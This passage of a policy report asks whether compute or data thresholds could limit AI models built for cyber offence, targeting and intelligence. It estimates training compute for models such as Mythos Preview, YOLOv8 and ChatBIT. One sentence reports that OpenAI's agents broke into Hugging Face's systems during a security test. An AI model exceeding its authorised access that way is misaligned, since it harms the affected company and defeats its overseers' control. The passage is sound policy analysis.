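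OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at the Critical cyber level, the first time it had done so. Under its rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the judgement on automated tests and on expert assessments against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen relevant material in training, so the company built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

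The suspected contamination complicates a domain threshold, because published accounts of software flaws can enter a general-purpose model's training data even when the developer does not intend to train a hacking model.

### Which skill needs a large model?

Having the largest model seems to matter less for finding software flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, tried Mythos Preview after using several AI scanners, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

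After Mythos Preview came out, reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

The evidence for a jump in exploit development is much stronger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a test with 898 known vulnerabilities and a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit of the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers work for Anthropic, which ran the trials of its own models, but academics at several universities built the test. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber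 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the training compute of these models, so nobody outside the companies can use these results to establish a relationship between exploit skill and training compute. The results fit the idea that exploit skill grows with general ability, which tends to grow with compute.

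### Simulated attacks at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested how far models can get through a whole attack. It built a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model gets access to the network, an instruction to attack it, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

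AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 over ten attempts and never finished. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

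The simulated company was also an easy target. It had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

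Even so, models' cyber capabilities are improving quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In April, Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment, but by May it had also completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

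According to Epoch AI, the change arose because evaluators first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, from partway through development, and later a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. The amount of compute that separated the two versions is not public. If most of the difference came from training after pre-training, a count that covers only pre-training would give both versions the same figure.

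The compute used to run a model also matters. AISI found that the models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more than 100 million tokens. For a model with 170 billion parameters, a 100-million-token attempt would take at most 3.4 × 10^19 operations, so ten attempts would take about as many as the specialised training of the security model described next.

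### A specialised model: Foundation-Sec-8B

Foundation-Sec-8B is an open model that the networking company Cisco released in 2025 for security teams. Cisco started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and continued the training on about 5 billion tokens of security text. The usual formula gives:

- base model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations
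- security training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^20 operations

The domain compute is therefore about 1/400 of 10^23 operations, and the domain share is 0.03%. Cisco's stage would cost less than $200 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. To reach 10^23 operations with a model of this size, Cisco would have needed about 2 trillion tokens of security text, or 400 passes through the text it had.

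These figures leave out any security text in the data Meta used to train the base model. If one token in 3,000 of that data dealt with security, the base model had already processed as much security text as Cisco added. Counting that text would then double the domain compute.

Cisco reported that the small extra stage helped Foundation-Sec-8B match Llama 3.1 70B, a general model trained with almost nine times as much compute, on certain security tasks. Those tests mostly measured knowledge, such as matching a reported flaw to its type, and don't show that the model could carry out an attack. Its compute figures are still relevant because a defence ministry could put its own collection through the same process with about the same amount of compute.

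### Cyber versions of general models

Several cyber models released in 2026 are general-purpose models with different restrictions. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields, including cybersecurity. A threshold on training operations or security data could not separate the two, because they share the same training.

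OpenAI handles Astra in a similar way. The exploit scores it published come from the version available through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders, and ordinary users get a more restricted one. Epoch AI's benchmark data also lists GPT-5.5-Cyber separately. If OpenAI made that model from GPT-5.5 with a little further training, or just by relaxing the refusals, its total compute would be almost the same as GPT-5.5's.

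A government that trains its own model doesn't need the restricted configuration. Anthropic notes that versions without safeguards exist during training, including one it calls "helpful only". A military laboratory could keep that version.

### Four possible triggers

A rule on cyber-offence models could depend on the share of security data in training, the compute used to train on that data, whether the model was trained on hacking tasks, or the developer's stated purpose. The table applies each criterion to the three models whose developers have said most about where the models' hacking skill came from.

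| Trigger | Foundation-Sec-8B | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security data is more than half of training | No (0.03%) | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Security domain compute above 10^23 | No (2.4 × 10^20) | Depends on the definition of security data | Depends on the definition of security data |
| Trained directly on finding or exploiting flaws | No, on text | No, by Anthropic's account | Yes |
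| Stated purpose is attack | No | No | No |

Even a model made specifically for security work falls far below a threshold based on the share of security data in training, unless officials count only the last stage, where its share was 100%. Counting only that stage would also cover any company that adapted an open model to its own security manuals.

A domain-compute threshold of 10^23 operations would miss Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B but could cover nearly every large chatbot, since the largest models reach it with a tiny share of security data. Lowering the threshold to 10^20 would cover Cisco's model, but also any model trained with 10^26 operations if one token in a million dealt with security. Officials would also have to decide which code counts as security data.

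**Training in simulated networks.** A developer can train a model by letting it practise on networks like AISI's and rewarding success. Of the four triggers, this one comes closest to identifying training for attack, and the compute used can be counted. Suppose a model with 170 billion parameters makes attempts up to the length AISI allowed, and each token takes two operations per parameter to generate and six to learn from. One attempt then takes at most 1.4 × 10^20 operations, so the model would reach 10^23 after 700 attempts or more, which a serious training programme could easily run.

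The difficulty is that developers also use the same software for testing. The automatic scoring that makes ExploitGym a good test of a model's skill would also make it a good training exercise. The only difference is whether the developer updates the weights afterwards. General exercises in programming and operating a computer probably teach much of the same skill. If Anthropic's account is right, this trigger would have missed Mythos Preview and covered GPT-5.3-Codex, which was almost certainly weaker, since OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate attacks from start to finish.

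Regulating particular training runs may still be practical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, and held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements for training environments. A developer can evidently identify and stop a class of training runs, at least when it wants to.

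A threshold that applied only to models described as weapons would miss all three models, because none of the developers describes its model that way. Treasury's investment rule is much broader and covers models intended for cybersecurity or penetration testing. Cisco's model would meet that test, and Mythos Preview might too, since Anthropic listed penetration testing among the work it expected its partners to do. Gupta and Reddie would ignore purpose and count any system that can generate exploits for previously unknown flaws as weaponised. Their definition easily covers Mythos Preview and Astra, but it depends on capability and so needs no compute threshold.

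### The overlap with defence

Security teams search their own software for the same exploitable flaws that attackers look for. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching a program or someone planning to break into it. Writing an exploit also has a defensive use, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is part of why Mythos Preview produced few false alarms.

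Defenders are already using these models on a large scale. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed. These are the company's own figures, and a fixed finding may be trivial. Still, they suggest that limiting the training of such models would hinder people who protect software.

Developers try to separate attack from defence when someone uses the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring sorts activity into three groups:

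1. Prohibited use, which is rarely innocent, such as developing computer worms.
2. High-risk dual use, which has some innocent purposes but could do great harm, such as exploit development.
3. Dual use, which is often innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic did not block any of the three for its vetted partners. For general releases, it planned to block prohibited use and most high-risk dual use. On 6 October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for versions with fewer blocks. OpenAI expected its safeguards on Astra to interfere with some legitimate work at first.

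All of this depends on a company controlling access to the weights, because it can look at the request, the customer and the pattern of activity. An official who had only the training records would see a model that can find flaws and write exploits, but couldn't tell whether it was meant for attack or defence. A cap agreed between states would therefore limit each side's ability to repair its own networks as well as its ability to attack the other's. It would be hard to persuade a government to accept that if it expects attacks from criminals and from third countries that haven't signed.

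### The best case for a cyber threshold

Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter works better for cyber models than for protein models, where a medium-sized model may perform best. The leading cyber models are general-purpose ones from a few very large developers, and small models seem to lack exploit development, the skill that has improved most. A general compute threshold would probably cover the leading models without referring to security data.

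A domain threshold could be useful below that level. A regulator might require a report on any model whose total training compute, including the base model's, exceeds 10^25 operations, if its developer also trained it on scored exercises in finding or exploiting flaws. The report would lead to tests like AISI's, preferably with active defenders. Few developers would have to report, and defenders could keep training and using their models. The rule would leave out Foundation-Sec-8B, whose total is below 10^24, but nothing published suggests it is dangerous.

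The case for this rule would weaken as the skill spread. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. If some of them have open weights, a state could start from one and add only a little training of its own. Even with a trillion-parameter base model, processing as much text as Cisco used would take only 3 × 10^22 operations. A rule that counts the base model would still cover the result, but only if the state disclosed which model it had started from and what it had added.

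## Could a compute threshold limit targeting or intelligence models?

Unlike the leading cyber models, targeting models are usually small. Training a good ship or vehicle detector can take less than a thousandth of the 2023 biology threshold of 10^23 operations. Intelligence services rely more on language models, which need more compute to train, but adapting an existing one may take no more compute than training a detector. In both fields, a threshold low enough to limit these models would also cover a great many civilian ones.

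### What targeting models do

Targeting software usually does several jobs. A detector draws a box around each object of interest in an image or video frame. A classifier labels the object, for example as a tank or a lorry, and most modern detectors do this in the same step. A tracker links the boxes across frames to follow a moving vehicle, often using ordinary geometry with no trained network of its own. A ranking model orders the results by priority for whoever decides what to attack.

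Ranking doesn't require images. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, describes Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza to list tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender picked out people with characteristics it had learned to associate with membership in an armed group, and its known error rate was 10%.

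Nobody has published Lavender's size, but a model that scores people from a table of records takes very little compute to train. A hypothetical network with a million weights, trained for 100 passes on the records of two million people, would take about 1.2 × 10^15 operations, which one A100 chip could do in four seconds.

### Counting one detector

Detectors need more compute than this because images contain far more data. YOLOv8 is a widely used family of detectors from Ultralytics. According to Ultralytics' *YOLOv8 vs YOLOX*, the largest version has 68.2 million parameters and needs 257.8 billion operations to process one image of 640 by 640 pixels. Training takes about three times as many operations per image because it includes a backward pass.

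Developers usually train and compare such models on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 118,000 training images. MMYOLO's *模型库和评测*, the results page of an open-source toolkit for detectors, lists 500 passes through COCO for YOLOv8. This gives:

training compute ≈ operations per image × 3 × images × passes

2.578 × 10^11 × 3 × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 4.6 × 10^19

That is about 1/2,200 of the biology threshold of 10^23 operations. One A100 could do the run in 41 hours at full speed, for about $30 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. A team that repeated the run a hundred times to try different settings would still use less than a twentieth of the threshold.

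The estimate depends on what counts as an operation. MMYOLO lists the smallest YOLOv8 model at 4.4 billion operations per image and Ultralytics lists it at 8.7 billion, almost certainly because MMYOLO counts a combined multiplication and addition as one operation. Under MMYOLO's convention, the training total would be 2.3 × 10^19. The total also depends on image size. Doubling the height and width of each image, which helps detect small objects seen from the air, roughly quadruples the compute.

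An official who applied the language-model formula and counted each image as one token would get 2.4 × 10^16, which is about 1,900 times too low because the network uses each weight many times per image.

More compute would not necessarily produce a better detector. According to MMYOLO's *Training testing tricks*, large detectors trained for 500 passes over COCO tend to overfit.

Civilian detectors also differ little from military ones. COCO's 80 categories, for example, include trucks, boats and aeroplanes as well as dogs and umbrellas.

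### The Zhousidun images

In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a dataset called Zhousidun on Roboflow, a website for sharing images and training object detectors. The name means "Zeus's shield", the Chinese nickname for Aegis, the American naval air-defence system. The dataset held 608 images, mostly of American *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers.

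In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) traced the upload to an account that appeared to belong to ShanghaiTech University and thought someone had probably published it by accident. They could not tell whether a military scientist, an academic or an undergraduate hoping for a defence job had made it.

To find out what such a dataset could do, Gupta and colleagues trained a detector on it themselves. They chose the second-largest YOLOv8, reasoning that no state was likely to have better detection models than the public ones. They trained it on 557 of the images for 200 passes, using ten Nvidia P100 chips, a model from 2016. Ultralytics' figure of 165.1 billion operations per image puts the run at:

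1.651 × 10^11 × 3 × 557 × 200 ≈ 5.5 × 10^16

One A100 running at full speed could do this in three minutes. If the model started from weights already trained on COCO, as detectors often do, the total would be about 3 × 10^19 operations, and training on the naval images would account for 0.2% of that.

The detector scored 0.926, where 1 means that it found every object and raised no false alarms, on the 51 images that Gupta and colleagues had held back. They then built a computer-generated scene of a destroyer at sea and tested the detector on views of it from many angles.

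| Test | Score | Share of radars and launchers found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the dataset | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Simulated scene, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Simulated scene, oblique views | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Simulated scene, views from near overhead | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

The detector missed most of the equipment in the simulated scene, but most of what it did report was correct. Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military was likely to field it. It performed poorly because of its images, which came from news sites, military press releases and low-quality Google Earth screenshots. Roboflow had also squashed them into squares. Training scores levelled off at around the 150th pass, so more compute would not have helped. Gupta and colleagues expected that adding a small set of real drone images and using better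 pre-training and fine-tuning methods could make the weak model powerful.

A compute threshold is of little use here because a harmless detector and a dangerous one may differ by only a few thousand good training photographs. Training on ten times as many images for the same number of passes would take 5.5 × 10^17 operations.

A rule could define targeting data by its labels. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on detecting ships and found that nearly all the methods draw a box around the whole vessel, which also has civilian uses such as catching illegal fishing boats and ships that evade sanctions. The Zhousidun dataset instead labelled the parts of a warship that someone might want to hit, though its photographs were ordinary and many would suit a model that counts ships in a harbour. Such labels are about as close as this field comes to the recognisable alphabet of a protein sequence.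 But training on this data would take very little compute. An A100 would reach a threshold of 10^16 operations, which would cover the Berkeley run, in 32 seconds.

### Ukraine's models and its data

Small models like these are already in use in war. Gupta and Reddie report that the Ukrainian military deploys models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. The deployed models run on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers that are roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200, a data-centre chip. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies* reports, citing the defence ministry, that dozens of AI systems are in use at the front. They guide drones, navigate without GPS, find camouflaged equipment and control automatic guns, and some try to forecast what the enemy will do.

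Ukraine's combat data is an unusual asset. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies would be able to train their software on it. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* notes that he described the data as one of the country's "cards" in negotiations. The government opened access in March, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August, and *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence companies will take part.

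The companies train their models on a platform called Avengers Labs without direct access to the databases of images, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukraine is the first country in the world*. The platform is built around 5 million labelled frames, mostly from the battlefield, showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. The ministry claims that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Nobody outside the ministry has published a check of those figures.

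Training a detector on this collection would still fall far below the biology threshold. Training the largest YOLOv8 on all 5 million frames for 500 passes, which is probably far more than it would need, would take 1.9 × 10^21 operations. That is about one-fiftieth of the 10^23 threshold and would cost about $1,350 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

Training on raw video could take more compute. In June 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence planned to train models for autonomous drones on 500,000 hours of footage. At 30 frames a second, that is 54 billion frames, and one pass through them with the same detector would take 4.2 × 10^22 operations. Three passes would cross 10^23. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a sensible developer would use far fewer. Using one frame per second would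 cut a single pass to 1.4 × 10^21 operations.

### Where a targeting threshold would have to sit

A threshold would have to be about 10^19 operations to cover the largest YOLOv8 trained from scratch. One A100 can perform that many operations in about nine hours at full speed, at a cost of about $7. If officials counted only the training on military images, the threshold would have to be about a thousand times lower to cover a run like the Berkeley one.

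No one has counted the civilian models above 10^19, but the number must be very large, since Epoch AI found at least 324 models above 10^23, a threshold ten thousand times higher. A threshold of 10^19 would cover serious work on driver assistance, medical scans, factory inspection and crop monitoring, and a student could exceed it with a gaming computer.

Restricting the threshold to models for military use would remove most of these, but the purpose test alone would then decide which models are covered, as it already does for military models in Treasury's investment rule. The lapsed export control on software for training satellite-image detectors also had no numerical threshold.

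Heim and Koessler's other condition, a manageable number of developers, is also not met. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has announced that over 100 Ukrainian companies are already training models on a single data service, Brave1 Dataroom. An agreement to cap targeting models would have to track all of these firms and their Russian counterparts, and many of them need only a few chips.

Larger vision models could change this if good detectors had to be large. Gupta and colleagues noted in 2024 that transformers built for images beat YOLO-type models by at least 17% on COCO. But the transformers were harder to train and poorly suited to the small computers on drones, so industry kept using YOLO. Onboard chips have improved since, and bigger detectors will presumably follow.

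A large multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, is more likely to help during development than on the drone. A developer could use it to label images and then train a small detector on the labels. If a model with 170 billion parameters processed 1,000 tokens per image, labelling 5 million frames would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. A general threshold would cover the training of the multimodal model, which has many other uses, but the detector would still be small. Cheaper labelling would weaken the case for a threshold because more developers could produce a good detector.

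### Unit 8200's language model

Intelligence work produces a lot of text and speech, so language models suit it better than image detectors do. A +972 Magazine investigation found that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence and cyber unit, was training a language model on Arabic conversations the unit had obtained largely by monitoring Palestinians. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and one put the training data at 100 billion words. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

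The unit had wanted to use OpenAI's model on its own closed network, but OpenAI refused. Existing models also handled formal Arabic better than the dialects people speak on the phone. The unit therefore set out to build its own model, with help from reservists who worked at technology companies. Analysts would be able to ask it, for example, whether two people had ever met, and get an answer drawn from many sources. The army's spokesperson did not answer specific questions but said that professionals oversee any use of such tools.

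Nobody has published the model's size. Suppose that it has 7 billion parameters, a common size for models that run on modest hardware, and that each word makes about 1.4 tokens. One pass through the data would take:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^11) ≈ 6 × 10^21

This is about one-seventeenth of 10^23. Text in Arabic dialects may need more than 1.4 tokens per word, but even at three the total is only 1.3 × 10^22. To reach 10^23 at 1.4 tokens per word, the unit would need a model with about 120 billion parameters or 17 passes through the data.

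A threshold low enough to cover the 7-billion-parameter version would also cover most civilian language models that developers train from scratch. Nature Middle East reports that Fanar, a civilian Arabic model from Qatar, was trained on more than half a trillion words, about five times the Unit 8200 figure. Training a model of the same size on that much text would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, so the civilian model would look more worrying if judged by compute alone.

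The content of the data doesn't distinguish intelligence models from civilian ones well either. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that dull calls, such as someone saying they are waiting outside the school, were "gold" for training because the model needs large amounts of ordinary speech. A transcript of such a call looks much the same whether a spy agency intercepted it or a volunteer donated it. A rule could define intelligence data by its origin, but an official would have to know how the agency collected it.

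The model may also matter less than the smaller models that Unit 8200 already uses to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. Sources described one that flags Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking", and others that the army has used to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. The sources linked these tools to a large increase in arrests in the West Bank. A speech or text classifier normally takes far less compute to train than a language model, so a threshold that covered the 7-billion-parameter model could still miss the tools linked to those arrests.

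### ChatBIT and the choice of base model

A service with less data or money can adapt a model that someone else has trained. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a version of Meta's LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on about 100,000 military dialogue records collected online. The researchers came from two civilian universities in Beijing and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body.

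The evidence that ChatBIT works is thin. Its developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, an academic chatbot built on the same base model. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. Higher scores on these measures are weak evidence that an analyst could rely on the answers. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, could not confirm the model's abilities or find out whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean".

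The compute was just as small. If each record held 1,000 tokens and the researchers made three passes through the data, the fine-tuning took:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 10^8 × 3 ≈ 2.3 × 10^19

This is about half as much compute as the COCO detector used, and would cost roughly $16. Zhang and colleagues planned to extend ChatBIT from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, so a model trained with little compute can still be intended for a wide range of military uses.

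If the base model's training is counted, the result depends arbitrarily on which version of Llama was used, and the sources disagree about that. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B, while Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but give the release date of the first version. Meta trained the first version on about 1 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, so the total is either 7.8 × 10^22 or 1.6 × 10^23 operations, on opposite sides of a 10^23 threshold. The military part is the same in both cases and makes up no more than 0.03% of the total.

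Meta's licence banned military use and espionage, but it did not prevent any of this because anyone could download the weights. A Meta director told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare strategies for aircraft.

### Company models and secret data

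The compute totals so far are low partly because the models are small. They rise quickly if a government gives a leading AI company access to classified text and the company trains one of its largest models on it.

Ukraine's platform shows how such an arrangement can work for images. British companies bring their models to the data, which stays under Ukrainian control. A defence source confirmed that Britain is considering using the data for decision support as well as finding targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Intelligence agencies have a similar reason to train models on closed networks. +972 Magazine reports that the CIA has built a chatbot-like tool for open-source material and that British agencies are developing language models of their own.

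If a company continued training a commercial 170-billion-parameter model on a classified archive as large as Unit 8200's, the training would take 1.4 × 10^23 operations, 24 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model requires for the same archive. The table lists this case with the others.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the Zhousidun images | 5.5 × 10^16 | 1/1,800,000 |
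| ChatBIT's fine-tuning (assumed record length and passes) | 2 × 10^19 | 1/4,300 |
| Largest YOLOv8 on COCO | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1/2,200 |
| Largest YOLOv8 on Ukraine's 5 million frames, 500 passes | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1/50 |
| 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion words | 6 × 10^21 | 1/17 |
| 170-billion-parameter model on 100 billion words | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.4 times |

Only the last run exceeds the threshold. A domain threshold of 10^23 that counted only classified or intercepted text would hardly affect civilian developers, who have no such text. This is the only case in either field where the threshold would be high enough to exempt small projects and specific enough to exempt civilian ones. But its usefulness depends on whether intelligence services need models that large.

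Some evidence suggests that a compute threshold would not limit targeting or intelligence models. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a military language model with 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware, and claims that it matches OpenAI's GPT-5 on military tasks. Training such a model on each additional billion tokens of military text would take at most 1.2 × 10^20 operations, even if every parameter were used for every token.

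The claim needs caution because it comes from the model's developers and rests on their own tests. The tests used questions whose answers came from official doctrine, and military specialists wrote or checked only some of them. The developers keep the questions secret on national-security grounds, though members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them. Recalling doctrine is also easier than connecting scraps of information from thousands of conversations, which is what Unit 8200 wanted. A larger model may well be better at making such connections.

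If it is, the reporting rule suggested for cyber models would also fit the largest intelligence models, with reports triggered by training on intelligence material instead of hacking exercises. It would produce few reports. It would miss every detector described here, ChatBIT, and a 7-billion-parameter version of the Unit 8200 model. Only the agency and its contractor would know that the training on secret text had happened.

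## Could the data be limited instead of the compute?

A data threshold limits the amount or type of data used to train a model, however much compute the training takes. It could in principle cover small detectors and fine-tuned models whose training compute falls far below any workable compute threshold, since these also need data. The idea is most developed in biology, where Epoch AI judges that data constrains models more than compute does. But a data threshold depends on someone other than the model's developer controlling the data, and armies and intelligence agencies mostly control the data they use.

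### The counts in the US bulk-data rule

American law already sets numerical limits on data, but they apply to sales and other transfers, and a company may still train whatever it likes on data it holds. *Executive Order 14117* (Biden, 2024) directed the Attorney General to restrict the flow of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other "countries of concern", partly because these countries could use large datasets to build and improve AI systems. The resulting rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect in April 2025 and was fully in force by that November, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ Data Security Program compliance* (2025).

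The rule has a separate threshold for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Counts as "bulk" above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human "omic" data (broad measurements of gene regulation, proteins or RNA) | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location data (accurate to within 1,000 metres) | 1,000 devices |
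| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

The count covers all data transferred between the same two parties in twelve months, so splitting a sale into small batches doesn't lower it. Removing names or encrypting the records doesn't lower it either. A mixed dataset is subject to the lowest threshold for any data type it contains.

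Above the threshold, an American company may not sell the data to a buyer in a country of concern, or to a foreign company at least half owned by such a country or its residents. It may still give a Chinese contractor, employee or investor access if it meets specified security requirements, except to human omic data. Private plaintiffs have also sued advertising companies over alleged transfers of this kind. White & Case (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026 a federal court in Illinois allowed one such case, against Index Exchange, to go ahead.

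Two of the rule's examples concern AI directly. In one, an American subsidiary that runs self-driving cars may not sell the cars' location records in bulk to its parent company in a country of concern for use in developing AI. In the other, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and knows, or should know, that users can get the chatbot to reproduce them. Licensing that chatbot to a buyer in a country of concern counts as transferring the records.

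The officials who wrote the compute thresholds seem to have looked mainly at existing models. The Department of Justice instead ranked the types of data by sensitivity and set its thresholds in powers of ten, which it said was the finest distinction the evidence could support. Commenters asked for higher thresholds, lower ones or none at all. The department contacted each of them for supporting evidence and learned nothing that would help it choose.

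These counts are a poor measure of how much a model could learn from the data. The genomic threshold is 100 people, whether the dataset holds their whole genomes or only parts of them. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, so 100 whole genomes contain about 300 billion, while one short gene from 100 people comes to a few hundred thousand. Counting people makes sense for a rule about blackmail and espionage, but a limit on training would need a different unit.

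The rule also doesn't cover most of the data a military model would train on. It excludes data that doesn't relate to a person, such as pictures of tanks, and it exempts the official business of the US government. It excludes pathogen data too, because public health depends on sharing it.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls for some of that pathogen data. The proposal started from a meeting where more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. The meeting marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for such controls.

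The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, by what an AI model could learn from it. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | What falls in it | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
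| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, with a physical security key |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Pre-screening, with the closest monitoring |

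The levels describe types of data and set no quantities. Bloomfield and colleagues leave it to a future regulator to name the virus families and decide how much data puts a dataset in each level. They call their examples preliminary.

The upper levels would use trusted research environments. An approved researcher sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results come out. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also stay inside. England's OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to health records in this way. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works for very large training runs, which might need special computing clusters.

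An independent Pathogen Data Board, created by Congress, would control access. Its rules would bind all scientists, including those without federal funding. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review each decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would handle the more worrying experiments itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The deadlines and appeals respond to complaints about the National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

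The scheme covers only newly created data, which spares the Board the hopeless job of recalling what is already public.

### Why data might be easier to govern

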